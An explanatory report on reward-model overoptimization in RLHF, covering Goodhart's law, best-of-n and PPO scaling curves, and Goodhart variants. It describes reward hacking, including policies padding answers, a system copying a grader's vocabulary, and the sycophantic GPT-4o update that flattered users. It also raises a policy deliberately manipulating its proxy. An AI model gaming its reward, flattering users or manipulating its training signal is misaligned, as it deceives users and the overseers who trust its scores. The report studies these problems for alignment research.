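# Reward-model overoptimization as a measured case of hidden value errors

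## What is a reward model, and how can it hide an error?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number estimating how good the answer is. Developers of language models train it on human judgements, usually choices between two answers to the same prompt. Because collecting judgements from people is slow and expensive, the developers use the reward model instead, which can score millions of answers that those people will never see. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), was central to turning text predictors into assistants.

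A reward model's score is an estimate, and it has errors. When developers push a language model toward higher scores, its answers usually improve at first. If they keep pushing, the score often keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimization. This interests people who worry about AI systems with slightly wrong values, because experimenters can query a network that contains a small mistake about what people want, optimize against it more strongly in steps, and measure what happens.

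### From comparisons to a score

Many later studies follow a method that OpenAI researchers used in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) to train a model to write short summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers started with a language model that had already learned from human-written summaries. Paid labelers read a post with two candidate summaries and picked the better one. The published dataset contains 64,832 of these choices. The team fitted a reward model to the choices, then trained the language model to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. The model being optimized against the reward model is called the policy, and the initial policy is that model before this optimization begins.

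The fitting needs a rule that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If outputs A and B answer the same prompt and have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(a person prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and a score of 2.5 has no meaning by itself. In the common implementation, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), developers take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the weights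 until the formula makes the recorded choices as probable as possible.

In an example from the same survey, someone asked two language models who the president of South Africa was. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that such facts can change and are worth checking. The person preferred the second answer, but the data include only the choice, not the reason for it. The preferred answer had the right name, but it was also longer and more cautious, so a rule that rewards length or caution fits this comparison as well as a rule that rewards truth. Unless the data also include comparisons in which the correct answer is shorter or less cautious, the reward model may learn either rule.

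Reward models do learn such rules. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on summaries they had deliberately made worse. For posts whose writers were telling a story and not asking for advice, they added "What should I do?" to the end of a good summary. The smaller of their two models, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored the original summary higher only 34% of the time. The larger one, with 6.7 billion, did so 75% of the time, but it did worse than the smaller one on another test. It scored a post's title above the same title printed twice in only 58% of cases, compared with 85% for the smaller model.

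### Optimizing against the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The policy generates n outputs for the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the highest-scoring output becomes the answer. In reinforcement learning, the reward model also scores the policy's outputs, but an algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), then updates the policy's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

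To compare amounts of optimization, researchers measure how far the optimized policy has moved from the initial policy, using the KL divergence. For each output from the optimized policy, they divide its probability under that policy by its probability under the initial policy and take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over many outputs, measured in nats. It is zero if nothing has changed, and 5 nats if every output the optimized policy writes has become about 150 times more probable than before. In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a multiple β of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the policy's outputs similar to the text the reward model learned from.

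For best-of-n sampling a short formula gives the figure:

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

The formula can be derived by ranking the initial policy's outputs by score, with u as an output's position, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Best-of-n returns position u with density n·u^(n−1), because the other n−1 draws must all rank lower. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected outputs gives the formula. As n grows, the selected outputs concentrate near the top. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that at n = 64, about half of them come from the top 1% of scores.

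For years, researchers treated the formula as an exact equality. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is an upper bound. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Its KL divergence can never exceed 0.69 nats, however large n becomes, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to the actual KL divergence when the n samples are unlikely to include duplicates. That condition usually holds for answers several paragraphs long but fails for one-word replies.

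### Proxy, gold, and Goodhart's law

An experimenter cannot detect a reward model's errors from its own scores alone, and so needs a second score to represent true quality. Human judges can supply it but are expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model instead. This model, with 6 billion parameters, labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a policy against a small model while recording the large model's scores. The small model's score is called the proxy reward, and the large model's score is called the gold reward. As the researchers note, this setup cannot measure any difference between the large model's labels and what people really want.

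The idea behind the experiment is Goodhart's law, an adage older than language models that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy. The adage does not specify when this happens or how much harm it does.

Overoptimization differs from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. Lambert explains in *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF that an overoptimized policy really has become better at earning proxy reward, even on new prompts, but higher proxy reward no longer means better performance on the true goal. Testing the policy on new prompts with the same reward model therefore won't reveal the problem.

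### Latent divergence

In this report, a latent divergence is a difference between proxy and intended preferences that does no visible harm at the optimization strengths tested so far. The same flaw can therefore be latent for someone who has tested only up to n = 10 and obvious to someone who has tried n = 10,000.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, come closest to a formal version of this idea. They define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the behavior of some base policy. One of their examples is average vehicle speed as a proxy for short commutes, which works well as long as people drive normally. The definition doesn't limit how far the proxy and the true reward may differ in situations that the base policy rarely or never reaches. They define reward hacking as optimizing the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than it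 was under the base policy.

Some divergence of this sort is close to unavoidable. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. The paper shows that, over the set of all stochastic policies, this requires one of the two rewards to be constant. Laidlaw and colleagues take this to mean that only proxies that match the true reward up to scaling are left. A developer therefore learns very little from hearing that a reward model has flaws, and needs to know how rare the affected outputs are and how much optimization it takes to reach them.

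*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a toy example in which a model produces one of three outputs, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and a flawed reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Over the model's ordinary outputs, score and acceptability correlate at 0.88, yet the rarest and worst output has the highest score. Best-of-n selection on these scores shows the pattern of overoptimization, with average acceptability rising from 0.74 with no selection to 0.84 at n = 4, then falling to 0.47 at n = 100.

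### One output in ten thousand

Real flaws can be much rarer than 2%. Suppose one in 10,000 of a policy's answers relies on an invented source, and the reward model wrongly scores these answers above all others.

The standard check on a reward model is its accuracy on held-out comparisons. Gao and colleagues held out 10,000 pairs, or 20,000 outputs, of which about two would be of the bad type. If the reward model gets both comparisons wrong, its accuracy drops by 0.02 percentage points. For a reward model that is right 75% of the time, the sampling error on 10,000 pairs is about 0.4 points, roughly twenty times larger than that drop. Roughly one test set in seven would contain no outputs of the bad type.

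Best-of-n sampling selects the bad answer whenever it appears among the n draws, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Distance d = √KL | Chance that best-of-n returns the bad type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 9.5% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 99.8% |

The reward model is the same in every row. A tester who stops at n = 10 sees the bad answer once in a thousand prompts and finds the other answers better than before. Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the scores of two reward models track true quality identically except in the top fraction δ of outputs, the average quality of their best-of-n outputs can differ by at most the full range of quality times 1 − (1 − δ)^n. When n is far below 1/δ, this bound is tiny, so it is hard to tell the sound model from the flawed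 one by measuring quality.

With reinforcement learning, the size of the scoring error matters as well as the ranking. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible policy multiplies each output's initial probability by exp(r/β), where r is the output's score, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the bad type scores g points above all other outputs, and the others tie, it makes up 1.5% of the policy's outputs at β = g/5 and 69% when the penalty is halved to β = g/10.

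*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a reward model that ranks most outputs correctly but reverses the order of the best ones. Performance can look acceptable at small KL divergence, then collapses as the divergence grows. By contrast, a reward model that orders the top 10% correctly and misgrades the rest comes close to the best achievable result at moderate KL divergence. The first reward model would score higher on accuracy over all pairs, even though the second is better to optimize against.

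### How much does accuracy miss in practice?

A reward model's accuracy is the share of output pairs it orders as the true reward would, so accuracy depends on which pairs are in the test. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that benchmarks often contain outputs unlike those the policy produces in training, so accuracy on them may mislead. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the mismatch between how well a reward model predicts on its training data and how well it predicts on the optimized policy's outputs.

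In Stiennon and colleagues' study, the larger reward model agreed with labelers on 70% of pairs of summaries from the model before reinforcement learning and on 62% of pairs from the optimized policy. But the labelers' agreement with one another also fell, from about 71% to 60%. Much of the reward model's drop probably occurred because the optimized summaries were better and more alike, which made them harder to compare.

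Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, used each in turn as the gold reward, and optimized policies against the others. Accuracy predicted how well the policies performed, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO, but reward models of similar accuracy could still lead to quite different results.

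The rare-output example may also overstate the usual problem. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 outputs per prompt. The top-scoring eighth of outputs was worse than average in only 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of which involved writing code. Plain ranking accuracy was almost as good as a measure of only the top scores at identifying the combinations in which a cap on n would help. These results are decent evidence that large errors near the top are uncommon in existing reward models and tend to lower ranking accuracy. They provide little evidence about errors that affect 1 in 10,000 outputs, since a pool of 32 outputs would contain one only about 0.3% of the time.

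Ordinary tests have also missed errors in deployed systems. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed almost anything they said, and withdrew it three days later. Part of the reward came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Lambert recounts that the update did well on offline benchmarks and that users in trials preferred it. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

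### An error in the scorer or in the policy

All these examples concern a scoring function. A trained policy could also have aims that differ from what its developers intended, even if the reward model were perfect. Best-of-n sampling separates the two problems because it doesn't change the policy's weights. When best-of-60,000 returns the invented source 99.8% of the time, the policy still writes it only once in 10,000 tries, so the fault lies entirely in the scoring.

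Reinforcement learning changes a policy's weights and could give it new aims, such as pursuing the reward itself. The overoptimization experiments measure hidden errors in reward models, but detecting new aims in the policy would take different evidence, because proxy and gold rewards score what the policy writes and not why it writes it. Gao and colleagues did not think their models could manipulate the proxy on purpose, and they warned that their fitted curves may break down for models that can.

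## How is overoptimization measured, and what do the curves look like?

Developers had often seen language models overoptimize a reward model, but Gao and colleagues published the first systematic measurement of the effect in October 2022. Later studies still follow their design. They found that two short formulas describe how gold reward changes as optimization gets stronger, one for best-of-n sampling and one for reinforcement learning.

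### Why a model replaced the human judges

Finding the point where quality starts to fall requires measuring small differences many times. If judges compare answers from two versions of a policy, measuring a win rate near 50% with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 10,000 judgements. A curve with 20 such points would take 200,000. That is about three times the number in Stiennon and colleagues' published dataset, and Gao and colleagues wanted many curves.

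A gold reward model avoids this expense and scores the same answer the same way every time. Gao and colleagues used the reward model from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system for following instructions. OpenAI had trained that reward model on human comparisons. The policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, already trained on human-written demonstrations.

In all 100,000 labeled pairs, the preferred output was the one with the higher gold score, so the labels were cleaner than human ones. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) note in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that human annotators typically agree with each other only 60–75% of the time, and their version of the experiment includes runs with a quarter of the labels flipped. Gao and colleagues had tried drawing labels at random according to the gold model's confidence, but dropped this because the results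 were noisier.

The researchers left out two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, which did little better than chance on the held-out pairs. They shifted all scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1. A gold reward of 1 therefore means that the optimized policy's average gold score is one standard deviation above the initial policy's.

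### Measuring along the curve

For reinforcement learning, the researchers ran PPO with no KL penalty and recorded the gold reward as the policy moved away from its starting point. For best-of-n sampling, they used a shortcut, because drawing fresh batches of outputs for every value of n would waste most of the outputs. OpenAI's April 2022 blog post *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains this shortcut.

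The experimenter draws N outputs once and ranks them by proxy reward. Now imagine picking n of the N at random. The output in position i from the bottom has the highest proxy reward of the n if it is picked and all the others come from the i − 1 outputs below it. This happens with probability

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Weighting each output's gold score by this probability and adding up gives the average gold reward of best-of-n. The same pool serves for every n up to N.

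The horizontal axis of the curves is the distance d, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes to a policy, doubling the change in its probabilities roughly quadruples the KL divergence, so the square root better reflects the size of the change. Gao and colleagues used KL divergence mostly because earlier work had used it.

A later result gives a stronger reason for taking the square root of KL. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that if the initial policy's scores have tails no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation σ, no method of optimization can raise the average score by more than σ√(2·KL), or about 1.41σd. This limit follows because the gain is at most KL/t + tσ²/2 for any positive number t, and this bound is smallest at t = √(2·KL)/σ. Plotted against d, the limit is a straight line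 through the origin, and it applies to both proxy and gold rewards.

### The two formulas

For best-of-n sampling, Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward R follows

R = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning

R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are positive numbers fitted to the data separately for each method. In both formulas, α sets how fast gold reward rises with distance, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. The researchers found the formulas by trying different ones on their data. They chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, before collecting any at n = 60,000.

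The turning point is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Putting that distance back into the formula gives a peak height of α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d. It reaches zero when log d = α/β − 1.

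| | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the turning point | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the turning point | α²/(4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which gold reward is back to zero | α/β | exp(α/β) |

A best-of-n curve returns to the initial policy's quality at twice the distance of its peak, and a reinforcement learning curve does so at about 2.7 times, so the reinforcement learning curve declines more gradually relative to its rise.

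The reinforcement learning formula can't be right for very small amounts of optimization, because its slope grows without limit as d approaches zero. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which keeps the slope finite, but it was much worse at predicting results at larger distances. They also tried a power of d, which added a third number to fit, but the best-fitting powers were so small that the curve was nearly the same as the logarithmic one.

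### A worked example

The numbers here are invented to show the shape of a curve. Take best-of-n sampling with α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Distance d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The gold reward peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to n of about 1,400. The curve is flat enough there that any n from about 480 to 4,500 gives a gold reward within 0.01 of the maximum, so even a careful experiment will locate the peak only roughly.

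At n = 100, the βd² term already subtracts 0.72 from an αd term of 1.90, so the reward model's errors remove more than a third of the possible gain. A tester who stopped there would see no sign of this loss, because gold reward would have risen at every step.

The damage past the peak is also modest. Best-of-60,000 is worse than best-of-1,000 but better than best-of-10, and far better than the initial policy. Gold reward would not fall back to zero until d = 5, which takes about 200 billion samples per prompt, too many to draw in practice. By Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, reward hacking would begin only beyond that point in this example, although the policy is already overoptimized once it passes the peak.

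### What the average leaves out

The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and results for a single prompt are much rougher. The paper gives one example, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a 12-million-parameter reward model choosing the answers.

| n | Selected answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
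| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

By n = 10, the policy had produced the right answer, a sponge. By n = 30, the reward model scored another answer higher, and the sponge was never selected again. Gold reward rose, fell and rose again. The gold model is also flawed here, since it scores the pothole answer above the sponge.

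Average scores can also hide differences among the best-scoring outputs, which matter most for optimization. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) therefore proposes comparing the full distributions of proxy and gold scores. The method puts both sets of scores on a common scale, then computes the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard statistic for how different two distributions are. The researchers measured this every 300 training steps on 2,000 instructions that the policy had not trained on.

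### Larger reward models

Gao and colleagues varied the size of the reward model while keeping the policy and the data fixed. For best-of-n sampling, α and β each changed roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so going from 3 million to 30 million parameters changed a coefficient about as much as going from 300 million to 3 billion. Larger reward models had a lower β and led to higher gold rewards.

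For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted reward models of every size, and only β had to change. The location of the peak is very sensitive to β. If α is 1 (again an invented value), lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106.

The proxy rewards were harder to model than the gold rewards. They appeared to grow roughly linearly with d when d was large, but linear fits predicted them poorly, and the researchers' extrapolations were too low at high KL divergence.

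### More comparisons

More training data also raised gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but only past a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than always predicting 50%, which gives a loss of 0.693 on held-out pairs. Reward models trained on 2,000 comparisons averaged a loss of 0.686, and four passes through the same 2,000 lowered it only to 0.684, with no change in gold reward. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655 and a substantially better policy, so the reward models needed new examples and not just more training steps.

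Larger reward models did not pass the threshold much sooner than smaller ones. The researchers were wary of this result, which contradicted other findings inside OpenAI. They also could not find a clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, took up that question with stronger models, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, ran best-of-n sampling up to n = 8,192 on 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached. This peak grew linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the fit explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, and their tests could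 not distinguish it from √(log M) for that proxy. With the larger proxies and noiseless labels, √(log M) fit measurably better.

With growth this slow, each further improvement takes much more data. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500. If the trend continued, an equal further improvement would take about 1.2 billion comparisons, 4,000 times as many as 300,000. The fit also begins at 600 comparisons, which makes a sharp threshold near 2,000 unlikely. That threshold may have been specific to GPT-3 models or to Gao and colleagues' setup.

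Aouad and colleagues also offer a theory of why data should matter this way. In their model, each possible response has a random quality, a prompt makes a fraction p of the responses relevant, and the policy can learn about quality only from M comparisons. The average gain then cannot exceed

σ√(2 · min(KL, log(1 + 2pM)))

The first term inside the minimum is the upper bound that Mroueh proved, and the second is a limit on how much can be learned from the comparisons. Moving the policy further helps only until the KL divergence reaches roughly log(pM), so ten times as much data allows only about 2.3 more nats of useful optimization.

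### Does a lower test loss mean a more robust reward model?

A reward model's loss on held-out comparisons falls with larger model size and more data. Gao and colleagues asked whether this loss alone determines how well a reward model holds up under optimization, so that a small model trained on plenty of data would do as well as a large one trained on little if their losses matched. They plotted loss against gold reward at n = 1,000 and found "some weak evidence" for this. If it were true, developers could judge how far to trust a reward model without optimizing against it.

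Later evidence is mostly unfavorable to accuracy as a predictor of policy quality. Wen and colleagues found that reward models with similar accuracy can produce quite different policies. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found cases where training on the more accurate reward model produced the worse policy. Their reward models are language models that read two stories and write a verdict on which is better. One kind gives the verdict immediately, and the other reasons in writing first. A fixed 32-billion-parameter gold model supplied the training labels and later rated the policies.

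At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the judges that answered immediately. But the judges that answered immediately trained the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons, and in five of the eight, the difference was larger than the uncertainty in the ratings. Within one reasoning judge's training run, a checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy also trained a better policy than a later checkpoint with 82.3% accuracy.

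These results call for caution, partly because the gold model may favor the same stories as the judges that came out ahead. It also answers immediately and belongs to the same family as the judges. When the researchers had a different, larger model compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the policy trained by the immediate judge in 42 of them, about the 40 expected by chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories that policy wrote at its highest-rated point in training opened with the same line, which few human readers would enjoy.

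Gao and colleagues compared reward models that differed only in size and data. Held-out loss may be more useful for such comparisons. The result from the partly trained judge suggests that held-out loss can mislead even then, though that is a single experiment.

### Why reinforcement learning uses more KL

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold reward, and far more to overoptimize. In best-of-n sampling, doubling n adds about 0.7 nats of KL divergence, however large n already is. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, each step changes a policy that earlier steps have already changed, and KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps roughly quadruples it.

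Coste and colleagues stopped best-of-n sampling at n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, because generating and scoring that many answers to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on an A100 GPU. They cut off their PPO graphs at 150 nats, which most runs did not exceed and which best-of-n sampling would need a 66-digit number of samples per prompt to reach.

Best-of-n sampling also achieves close to the highest proxy reward possible for a given KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues showed that its win rate against the initial policy is at most n/(n + 1). It comes close to that limit when ties are rare, so best-of-4 wins about 80% of the time, as scored by the reward model, with a KL divergence of only 0.64 nats. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proved that in the long run best-of-n outputs are distributed almost like those of the ideal policy, the one with the highest possible proxy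 reward within a given KL limit. That policy is also the target of reinforcement learning, so if reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence to reach the same reward, the excess must come from the training process.

Some of the excess probably has nothing to do with the reward. KL divergence counts every change in what a policy writes, whether or not the change affects quality. Suppose training leads a policy to begin every answer with a phrase it used to choose once in 1,000 times. That change alone adds 6.9 nats, more than best-of-1,000 sampling does, even if the phrase has no effect on quality.

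A policy can also change seriously while the KL divergence stays small. If a policy that used to give a disastrous answer once in a million times now does so once in a hundred, and nothing else changes, the KL divergence is about 0.08 nats, less than half that of best-of-2. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods, a point OpenAI had summarized as "not all nats are equal" a few months earlier.

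KL divergence works much better as a measure within a single method. Gao and colleagues got smooth curves with it, and when they switched to a larger policy, gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

### Gold reward against proxy reward

To compare best-of-n sampling with reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues also plotted gold reward against proxy reward. This graph shows how much true quality a policy has gained at each proxy score, regardless of its KL divergence. Both methods' curves rise and then bend down, and they look much more alike than they do when plotted against KL divergence. This suggests that much of the difference on the KL graph comes from the choice of axis.

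Early in training, reinforcement learning needed a higher proxy reward than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold reward, but it later peaked at a higher gold reward. Someone who compared the methods only at low rewards would therefore have picked best-of-n, which had the lower peak.

Aouad and colleagues' experiments also suggest that best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning have much in common. They tested best-of-n sampling and an idealized form of reinforcement learning that skips training. The idealized form takes the 8,192 answers already sampled for each prompt and gives more weight to those with higher proxy rewards, in the proportions that a perfectly trained policy would use under a KL penalty. Peak gold reward grew with the amount of data in the same way for both methods, and the fits were almost equally good. Because the idealized form only reweights existing answers,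 it cannot exceed a KL divergence of about 9 nats, far below what many PPO runs reach.

Proxy reward is difficult to use as a measure of optimization across reward models because each model has its own scale. A score of 2 from one may mean something different from a score of 2 from another. Gao and colleagues rescaled their proxies against the gold model's preferences before comparing them. A developer with only human judges has no gold model and would have to collect new human comparisons instead.

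## Why does true quality stop rising, and when does it fall?

The two fitted laws describe gold reward flattening and then falling, but they don't explain why. During the plateau, further optimization raises proxy reward but not gold reward, and during the decline it makes the outputs worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law.

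Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a plateau in a working defect-finding system where a language model graded the explanations. A new prompt raised the share of explanations that passed from 23.1% to 80.0% by making the system copy the grader's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at finding defects stayed the same.

An imperfect proxy doesn't necessarily make true quality level off or fall, because some errors, such as a constant added to every score, don't affect which output is chosen. The gold reward from best-of-n depends on the average gold reward of outputs at each proxy score. As n grows, best-of-n selects outputs with higher proxy scores, so its gold reward can fall only if that average goes down somewhere as the score goes up.

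*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) lists four possible curves for gold reward: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and immediate decline. It states as a theorem that, for any bounded measure of quality, gold reward under best-of-n sampling changes direction at most once as n increases. This holds if the average quality of outputs at each score changes direction at most once as the score rises, but not in general. For example, if outputs have quality 1 when their scores are in the top 0.01% or between the top 10% and the top 1%, and quality 0 otherwise, the average quality of the selected output is 0.09 at n = 1, 0.70 at n = 20, 0.06 at n = 500 and almost 1 at n = 100,000, so it rises, falls and rises again.

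### Noise slows the gain

In the simplest kind of error, the proxy reward equals the gold reward X plus random noise Z that has nothing to do with X. If both follow bell curves, Gao and colleagues show that the expected gold reward of an output with proxy reward p is

E[X | proxy = p] = E[X] + (p − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

An output with a high score probably has both high quality and noise that raised its score. Under the formula, quality and noise account for the score's distance above average in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, a score 2 points above average predicts quality only 1 point above average.

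The slope is always positive, so gold reward keeps rising with proxy reward, but more slowly. Here are the results of best-of-n sampling when X and Z both have mean 0 and variance 1.

| n | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Gold reward with no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Noise as large as the differences in quality reduces the gain by 29% at every n, but it never makes true quality peak and then fall. Gao and colleagues did observe peaks, so they concluded that either their noise had a different distribution or something other than noise caused the peaks.

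### A calibrated proxy does not overpromise

At n = 100, the selected output scores 3.55, but its true quality is 1.77. Khalaf and colleagues compare this gap to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value and so pays too much.

A developer can remove the gap, at least in principle. Suppose the proxy reward of each output is its expected gold reward given all the preference data, and the policy is chosen using only those data. Then, for whatever output the policy writes,

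E[gold] = E[ E[gold | data] ] = E[proxy]

This is the law of iterated expectation, by which the average of the conditional averages equals the overall average. It holds at every optimization strength, because the optimizer can only use information that the proxy already takes into account. If stronger optimization raises the expected proxy reward, it raises the expected gold reward by the same amount. In the example above, the calibrated proxy is half the raw score. Best-of-100 selects the same output as before, but the proxy now correctly predicts its value, 1.77. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the same remedy for this kind of error: "just use Bayes!"

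Real reward models don't meet these conditions. Training usually finds one set of weights that fits the recorded choices well, whereas a true expectation would average over every scoring function that could have produced those choices. That average also depends on a prior, meaning what the developer assumed before seeing any data, and for outputs unlike any in the dataset it depends almost entirely on the prior. Even a perfectly calibrated proxy is right only on average over the scoring functions that the data leave open, so true quality can still fall under the one that is actually correct.

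If gold reward falls while proxy reward rises, the proxy scores must be wrong in a predictable direction, because worse outputs get higher scores over some range. Someone with enough data from that range could correct the scores.

### A reward model that prefers longer answers

Suppose the length L of an answer, measured in standard deviations from the average, follows a bell curve. The reward model's score is L and true quality is L − L²/4, both without noise. Extra length therefore improves true quality up to L = 2 and reduces it beyond that.

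This reward model would look excellent in testing, because its scores correlate with quality at 0.94 across the initial policy's answers. The difference in quality between two answers is (L₁ − L₂)(1 − (L₁ + L₂)/4), so the reward model orders a pair correctly unless the two lengths add up to more than 4. It therefore orders 99.8% of pairs correctly. A developer would get the same model by fitting a straight line to quality, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

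For best-of-n sampling, average quality is m − (m² + v)/4, where m and v are the mean and variance of the length of the longest of n answers.

| n | Average proxy reward (length) | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.86 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.12 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | −0.44 |

True quality peaks near n = 30 and is below its starting level by n = 100,000. Only 2.3% of the initial policy's answers are longer than the ideal, so ordinary data contain few examples of the problem, and the divergence is still hidden at n = 10.

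Gao and colleagues also use length as an example. In other experiments with the same setup, they saw optimized policies write very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the ways a proxy can fail under optimization into four kinds, and much of the later literature uses its names for them.

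In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for random errors that raised it. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure.

In extremal Goodhart, optimization leads to unusual cases where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. The length example is an instance of a subtype called model insufficiency, where a simple rule fits ordinary cases well but leaves out terms that matter at the extremes. In the other subtype, the relationship changes past some point. For instance, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for.

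Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Suppose informative answers tend to be longer, but length itself has no value. Picking the longest of several ordinary answers would tend to find an informative one, but a policy that learns to pad its answers makes them longer without making them more informative.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own aims. In the standard story, which may not be true, officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

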